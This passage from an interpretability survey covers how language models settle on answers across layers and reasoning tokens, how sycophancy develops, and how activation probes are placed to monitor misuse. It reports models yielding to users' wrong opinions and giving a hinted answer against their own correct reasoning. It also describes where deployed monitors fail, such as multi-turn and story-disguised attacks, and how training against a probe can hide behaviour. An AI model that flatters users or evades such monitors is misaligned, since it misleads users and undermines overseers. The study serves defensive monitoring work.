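A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it answers, and it runs through all its layers again for every token. Suppose it receives the France prompt and writes "The passage says London, but the capital is really Paris, so the answer is". The next token will probably be "Paris", and an attention head can copy it from a few tokens back. If researchers find that "Paris" overtakes "London" at layer 20 of this last pass, they have measured the depth at which the model copies the answer, because it chose between the passage and its stored knowledge at an earlier token, possibly before it wrote "but".

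Writing out reasoning also means that a deeper layer is no longer always a later step in the computation. Within one pass, layer 5 cannot use anything that layer 28 computes. But each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer in the next pass, so a result from layer 28 can reach layer 5 one token later. A 200-token reply from a 32-layer model has 6,400 combinations of layer and token, and the choice between the prompt and stored knowledge could take place at any one of them or across many.

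A model's last forward pass does not always copy the answer it reached in its reasoning. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes eight maths answers in which a model worked out the right result, noted that a hint in the prompt was wrong, and then gave the hint's value.

### Timing an answer in tokens

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure how early a preference settles, counted in tokens instead of layers. At every point in a reply, they calculate how probable the model would make each possible final answer if it had to give one there. For a yes-or-no question,

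δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then define three quantities:

- Answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text.
- Commitment time is the first token before onset where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and after which the favoured answer never changes.
- Lead is answer onset minus commitment time.

This is the read-out sense of commitment, applied along the text instead of up the layers. Suppose the question is whether 12 + 7 + 5 + 9 is even. The total is 33, so the answer is no. With invented values of δ, the timeline might be:

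| Token | Text just written | δ | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | First sum, 19 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 24 | Second sum, 14 | −0.8 | No |
| 34 | Total, 33 | −4.5 | No |
| 38 | "odd" | −12.0 | No |
| 43 | "no" | | Answer onset |

If δ changes only at these tokens, the commitment time is 34 and the lead is 43 − 34 = 9 tokens. Token 12 does not count because the preference later flips, and at token 24 the margin is too small.

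The group gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct fixed five-line templates to fill in. Three versions asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, and a fourth asked which of two sums was larger. The group also ran a replication with tighter control over the output format.

| Task | Average onset | Average lead | Average lead, stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, original template | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
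| Even or odd, reworded template | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The template may explain much of the lead on the even-or-odd questions. The model has to write the total and then "even" or "odd" before its verdict, so the text already settles the answer several tokens before the official onset. The questions that compare two sums give better evidence of an early preference. In the main run, the preference settled about five tokens into the reply, probably before the model had finished writing the first sum. In the stricter run it settled around token 29, so this result also depends on the template.

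A settled preference can also be wrong. In eight of the model's ten mistakes on the comparison task in the main run, δ had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before onset.

Linear probes recovered δ best from layers 20 to 23 of 36, at relative depths of 0.57 to 0.66. But steering at layer 24 moved δ by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.58. In a small test, steering changed none of the written answers.

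Commitment time also can't be determined until the model has answered, because it depends on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule, treating the model as committed once δ passes 2 and has kept its sign for three tokens. On the even-or-odd questions, the answer favoured at that point matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

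*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* examines longer reasoning in nine models on seven benchmarks. After each step, it counts the model as committed if the logit lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3, then checks whether that answer has appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the answer's probability barely changed from one step to the next. The paper interprets this as the model continuing to reason after it has settled on an answer.

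The category also covers steps where the answer is already in the text but the lens does not show it. All 5,880 mismatches in Gemma-3-27B fell into this category because that model compresses its output scores.

Experiments that edit the reasoning give better evidence. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that much of this text is unnecessary for reaching the answer.

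The answer's probability was near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and often jumped near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise usually came in the last 13% of the layers. The late rise was strongest in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained further for reasoning. On MATH-500, a maths test, the answer's probability was 65,600 times as high at its last layer as at its first. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the probability was lower at the last layer than at the first. The gap between the reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart was much smaller at 7 billion parameters. Ratios this large depend heavily on how close to zero the first layer's probability is, and the logit lens tends to show answers late in any case.

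To test for causal effects, the study also edited the final token's vector at each of four depths, along the direction that the output matrix associates with the correct answer, and then let the model write a new reply. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the result changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. ProsQA is a planning test that uses invented words. "R1" marks the versions trained for reasoning.

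| Test | Model | 50% depth | 75% | 86% | 93% (7B) or 97% (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 7 | 23 | 18 |
| MATH-500 | R1, 7B | 12 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-32B | 25 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| MATH-500 | R1, 32B | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| ProsQA | R1, 7B | 38 | 25 | 27 | 35 |
| ProsQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| ProsQA | R1, 32B | 10 | 25 | 55 | 30 |

The largest figure, 55%, is 11 of 20 questions. The same model was most sensitive at 50% depth on maths, and the study does not claim that late layers always matter most.

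These figures probably overstate how often the answer depends on that direction. The edit was

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

where d is the answer's direction, of length 1. The study tried α at 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. With α = 1, the edit removes the component along d. With α = 10, it turns a component of 2 into −18. Some ProsQA replies then collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word, so a right answer could become wrong because the model had stopped writing coherently.

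Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared answers with and without reasoning. In five models, they used sparse autoencoders to find features active at the answer position in both cases, then removed those features from the run without reasoning, one layer at a time. Removing them in the middle to late layers usually lowered the answer's probability most. On a logic test, the largest drop came at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect was concentrated in layers 18 to 20 and 23 to 25, while in Qwen3-8B it was strong across most of the network.

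These peaks are for direct answers, so they do not show where a model settles on an answer while it reasons. Removing the shared features from the run with reasoning had a similarly large effect, but the group read that run only at the answer position. In one published example, the reasoning before that position already contains "So, the answer is B". The group also kept only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes every case where reasoning changed the answer.

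### Planning a later word

A model may also choose a word well before writing it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming poetry. They found that features for candidate rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model began the line that would end with one of them. Changing those features at the line break could change how the line ended.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, looked for the same behaviour in two small open models. Using the logit lens, Jacopin found rhyme words from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B (relative depth 0.56) through the last layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, they appeared in layers 11 to 14 but not in layer 15, the last. Jacopin then skipped groups of layers while Gemma completed ten couplets.

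| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5 to 9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22 to 25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24 and 25 | 8 of 10 |

Jacopin concludes that layers 22 to 25 are necessary for committing to a rhyme. The fall from two rhymes to none is weak evidence, because a model that rhymes 20% of the time would produce no rhymes in ten tries about one time in nine. The contrast between the last two rows is stronger evidence and points to layers 22 and 23, but skipping the last four layers may damage the output in ways unrelated to rhyme.

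Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to retain a rhyme. This is only a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from two models that differ in training as well as depth.

The experiments also provide little evidence about planning ahead. In one example, the prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", and the next word had to rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and added one for "around". Making this edit at the final prompt token raised the probability of "around" to 46%, but making it at any earlier token left the probability near zero. Because the final prompt token comes immediately before the rhyme word, the edit changed the choice of the next word. According to a July 2026 correction, the same edit at the line break has no effect in these models. Jacopin cites concurrent work in which Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3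 models and argued that such planning emerges with scale.

### How sycophancy develops during reasoning

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, come close to mapping sycophancy across both layers and tokens. They first measured how reasoning affects the final answer. For questions that each model answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion, the table gives the percentage on which the model switched to a wrong answer suggested by the user or attributed to a Stanford professor.

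| Model | User, direct answer | User, after reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in the three open models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The group then divided the open models' reasoning into ten equal parts. At each boundary, they used a tuned lens at every layer to compare the model's original answer with the suggested one. Before any reasoning, neither answer was clearly ahead in the early layers, and a preference emerged in the middle to late layers. Asking for reasoning weakened the preference for the suggested answer even before the model began to write.

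The preference shifted from the suggested answer to the original one during reasoning that corrected a sycophantic answer, and in the opposite direction during reasoning that introduced sycophancy. Feng and colleagues infer that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt. However, these shifts are partly built into the analysis, because they sorted the examples by the model's answers with and without reasoning. The curve for corrected answers therefore had to end on the side of the original answer. A stricter test would leave the examples unsorted and measure how well the preference at each point predicts the final answer.

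In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) directly measures how each sentence in the reasoning of four models affects their accuracy. The method generates 20 new continuations from just before the sentence and 20 from just after it. For example, if 16 of the first set and 5 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence has lowered accuracy from 80% to 25%. Duszenko calls a sentence an anchor if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning.

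Many of these anchors cannot mark a final commitment. In the study, 509 responses contained 1,462 anchors, nearly three per response. Accuracy cannot fall by 50 points more than twice without recovering in between, so the model must often have moved back towards the right answer after an anchor.

Probes distinguished sycophantic cases with 55% to 68% accuracy at the final prompt token and 73% to 78% at the anchor, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. This is plausible because random sampling can produce different text and different answers from the same prompt. But the search covered only the last quarter of each network's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, on which one of the four models is based, Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion reached the final prompt token from around layer 12, so the probes may have missed a signal that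 was present before reasoning began.

The length of a model's reasoning is not a useful substitute for measuring how that reasoning affects its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found no consistent relationship between reasoning length and sycophantic answers in models that process both images and text.

### Measuring layers and tokens together

To map how a model chooses between London and Paris, researchers would need to read its preference at several layers and at several points in the reasoning. Partway through a sentence, the logit lens would mostly show candidates for the next word, which may be "the" or "because". Researchers could instead append "So the capital is" at each point and read the layers at the end of that phrase. This would show what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning there. Duszenko uses a similar phrase to track answer probabilities, though only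 in the output.

Answer onset also needs a stricter definition for knowledge conflicts. The reasoning text may mention both cities long before the conclusion, as in "The passage says London, but I recall Paris". A program that looks for the first appearance of the final answer would then place the onset too early.

The causal part could use two runs with opposite instructions about which source to trust. Researchers would transplant the vector at one layer and token from one run into the other, then finish the patched run in two ways. In one, the model writes new reasoning after the transplant. In the other, the original reasoning stays in place and the model writes only the answer. Then, approximately,

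effect through the text = effect with new reasoning − effect with the original reasoning

Suppose a transplant at layer 14 of the final prompt token changes the answer in 60% of runs when the model writes new reasoning, but in only 10% when the original reasoning is kept. About 50 percentage points of the effect would then come through the written reasoning, and the last forward pass would mostly be copying the answer from it. If both figures were 60%, the choice would reach the answer through attention to earlier internal states, regardless of what the reasoning said.

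Each condition needs repeated samples, because a single chain of reasoning may reach its answer by chance. With 20 samples per condition, testing every layer of a 32-layer model at each of 200 tokens would take 256,000 runs for one prompt. Testing eight layers at ten points would take 3,200 runs. Researchers could use the smaller grid to find the stretch of text where the effect changes, then test every layer there.

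## Choosing layers for monitoring and intervention

Monitoring a model is easier than explaining it, because a monitor is useful whether or not the model uses the signal it detects. Changing the model's behaviour also requires causal evidence and a layer where an edit changes the output without making other answers worse. An engineer should therefore search separately for a layer to monitor and a layer to edit.

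### Where to start looking

A relative depth taken from another model is a reasonable first guess but a poor final choice. In the sycophancy experiments by Chen and colleagues, answer retrieval began at a relative depth of 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B. The same relative depth in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, is layer 23, but retrieval in that model began at layer 28.

The best layer can also depend on the design of the probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect people using the model Beam-501B-A23B for cyberattacks. They tried six designs on the vectors entering layers 23, 26 and 30. On validation data, layer 26 worked best for three designs and layer 30 for the other three.

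A practical search would train one probe at every tenth of the model's depth from about 0.3 to 0.9, then try more layers near the best one. The probes should be compared on kinds of input that were absent from the training data, at the false-alarm rate the finished monitor must meet. The chosen probe should then be tested on fresh data, because chance usually inflates the best of many scores a little.

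### One layer or several

The most direct comparison is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary chats, then tested it on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get around the model's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

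One possible reason follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. A linear probe on several layers adds up a score from each:

score = w₁ · h(1) + w₂ · h(2) + … + b

If the weights are w at layer 20, −w at layer 10 and zero elsewhere, the score is w · (h(20) − h(10)) + b, which depends only on what layers 11 to 20 added. A probe on layer 20 alone receives the running total and cannot separate what those layers added from what was already there. Using several layers may also help by averaging out noise, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

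A probe that reads every layer is larger, which gives it more room to learn shortcuts. In a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it needs 188,416 weights, compared with 4,096 for a probe that reads one layer.

The results from Hollinsworth's group don't settle whether to read one layer or several, because their axial probe and the averaged linear probes it beat read the same six layers. I would still read several layers by default, mainly to avoid relying on one depth.

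### Which tokens to read

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied how the probes combined readings across tokens. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which large amounts of code surrounded the request.

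| How the monitor combines tokens | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens, linear probe | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1 | 0.7 |

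Suppose each token in a harmful ten-token request scores 5 and each of the other million tokens scores −1. The average over the whole prompt is almost exactly −1, so it misses the request. The maximum is 5, which catches the request, but a single stray high score among a million harmless tokens would also raise the maximum. Averaging over ten tokens at a time still gives the request a score of 5, while a stray 5 among nine tokens at −1 averages only (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

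Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation among their deception probes. But their experiment compared different parts of a single response and did not test a short signal within a very long input.

A probe's performance also depends on how its training data is labeled. Alfano and colleagues trained one set of probes with a label for each passage of a conversation and another with a single label for the whole conversation. The passage-labeled probes scored about 0.90 at picking out harmful requests and the conversation-labeled probes about 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. An engineer therefore needs passage labels to interrupt a single step, but may not need them to queue conversations for review.

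A monitor can also insert a question into the context and read the model's activations there. Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted their yes-or-no question about unrequested actions after each of an agent's tool calls. Their best probe reached 98.7% AUC, against 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill's team had already found that a similar follow-up question worked well for detecting deception. The method adds tokens to process at every step, and the question needs careful wording. On longer episodes, Hollinsworth's group had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down.

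### What an early reading buys

Suppose a 32-layer model generates 50 tokens a second, so each pass takes about 20 milliseconds. A probe halfway through the network can raise an alarm roughly 10 milliseconds before the pass ends. That is long enough for software to edit the residual stream in the remaining layers, but far too short to consult another model or a person.

The edit has to fit into a narrow range of layers. In Llama-3-8B, probes detected conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge best at layer 14, and the steering method SpARE edits layers 13 to 16. Waiting for the probe's result at layer 14 would leave only layers 15 and 16 of that range to edit.

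A probe that reads every layer loses this head start. This hardly matters if the response to an alarm is to withhold the token, because the serving software can hold each token until its score arrives. Depth matters for timing only when the alarm triggers a change within the same forward pass.

A probe at any layer cannot detect harm in text that the model has not yet read or written. If a user first reveals the purpose of an attack in the tenth message, a probe cannot detect it in the ninth. In the test set used by Alfano and colleagues, 2,828 conversations contained passages labelled harmful. The first alarm came before the first such passage in 10% of these conversations, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%. The other 6% never set off an alarm. Some of the early alarms may be false, and others may reflect missed labels, since a manual check found that many flagged passages labelled harmless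 did seem harmful.

### When nearly every alarm is false

A monitor with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is bad, and the probe detects 95% of bad exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges:

- 100 are bad, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

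Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (about 0.9%) are real, so refusing every flagged exchange would block about 105 harmless ones for each bad one.

If a second classifier with the same error rates checks these alarms, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real ones and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 47% of the confirmed alarms are real. The second classifier needs more compute, but it runs on only 1% of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors. If both misclassify the same odd but harmless requests, the second stage removes far fewer false alarms.

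False alarms accumulate over long conversations. If each of 100 harmless passages has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the conversation has a 9.5% chance of at least one. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by the share of harmless conversations flagged. Their probe caught 94.1% of harmful conversations in the main test and flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work. If both rates held where one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, about 1.7% of alarms would be real.

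### Probes in working systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both combine a probe with a language model that reads the text. Reflection AI, the company behind Beam, uses a probe alone.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitored | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Beam-501B-A23B |
| Layers read | All, in tests on Claude Sonnet 4 | One in the middle | Input to layer 26 |
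| Text covered | Prompt and reply | Prompt | Prompt, reasoning, tool use and reply |
| Combining tokens | Moving average | Highest ten-token average | Small recurrent network |
| Second stage | Classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None |
| Share passed on | 5.5% of real traffic | About 8% of test cases | None |

Anthropic's design grew out of an earlier result. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, at almost no extra cost. In the newer system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the second classifier. The final score is

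0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Keeping the probe's output in the final score makes sense because, on recorded attacks, the errors of the probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of those flags would be correct. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers, while a two-stage system without a probe used 27.8%. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

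Google DeepMind's cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. It made fewer errors on the test data than either part alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now used in Gemini products.

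New kinds of input remain the main weakness of probes. Google's selected probe missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks, 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.5% of attacks disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6%, 13.5% and 20.7% of these attacks, respectively. Reflection AI's probe detected 97.8% of harmful conversations from its synthetic data and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. On deployment data, it detected 92.5% and flagged 6.9%, even though its training set included such data. When Reflection AI replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

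OpenAI also uses activation probes to monitor its internal traffic. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places them at "Layer 0", where "layer" means a stage of review. The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page also describes monitors that help detect and interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time.

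All of these designs need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer linear probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The effect on serving is more noticeable. With 64 simultaneous users, Reflection AI's probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the output loss to 0.6% but required a fifth processor.

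### Choosing how to intervene

When a monitor raises an alarm, the simplest response is to block the reply. Changing the model's behaviour instead could save the useful part of the answer, but it has side effects that researchers have measured unevenly.

| Intervention | Example | Benefit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering every prompt | SpARE in Gemma-2-9B, towards the passage | Followed 69.5% of the passages it had ignored | Accuracy fell to 76.8% on conflict-free questions it had answered correctly |
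| Steering every prompt with fewer features | Key-path method, same model and task | Followed 79.3% | Accuracy stayed at 99.2% on the same questions |
| Switching off one attention head | An opinion head in Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 44 points more accuracy under a wrong opinion | Up to 6 points less without an opinion |
| Training chosen layers | HARC, layers 25 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% | Refused 3.5% of harmless requests on one test |

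These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The two steering results, however, come from the same model and test, and they show that choosing better features and layers can remove most of the damage. The measured side effects also depend on which test is used. The low-rank repair for persuasion disturbed choices between harmless web pages much more than ordinary factual answers.

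Steering only when a probe raises an alarm should do less harm than steering every answer. If steering spoils 23% of the answers it touches, and the probe raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary questions, steering would spoil about 0.23% of ordinary answers. The real figure could be higher, because false alarms probably cluster on borderline questions, where steering may do more damage. Alfano and colleagues suggest steering in response to their probe's alarms, but they tested only the detection.

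A probe may detect that the prompt gives London and the model's stored knowledge gives Paris, but this doesn't show which is right. A system that automatically steers the model toward one answer therefore needs outside information about how far to trust the document in the prompt. Without that information, it is safer to show the user both answers.

Editing a few heads makes sense when researchers have traced the behaviour to those heads in the same model, and it needs no monitor while the model runs. It is harder to justify in Mistral and Gemma, where the opinion's effect is spread across more heads. Training chosen layers can change behaviour more broadly, but HARC also used a different training objective from ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't attribute its results to the choice of layers.

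### After the model changes

Updating a model can move a signal to another layer, rotate its direction or change its usual strength. In OLMo-3-7B, later training rotated the directions for moral content by about 40 degrees. An old probe aligned with the original direction would pick up about 77% of the signal (cos 40° = 0.77) if the signal's strength stayed the same. Other signals are more durable. For example, Pandey's probes still detected false statements after training had sharply reduced sycophancy.

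After a model update, the engineer should first run the old probe on a fixed set of labelled examples and a fresh sample of ordinary traffic. The probe may still rank bad cases above harmless ones while its old threshold flags far too many of both. If resetting the threshold isn't enough, the engineer has to train new probes and search the nearby layers again, but can usually reuse the text and labels. Alfano and colleagues trained partly on conversations that other models had produced, but they still had to run all 2.1 billion training tokens through Beam to get its activations. A new model would require another run.

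An intervention needs the same search and a new test for side effects, because an edit can keep its intended effect but start to damage other answers. Training a model to lower a probe's score is also risky, because the model may learn to keep the behaviour in a form the probe no longer detects.
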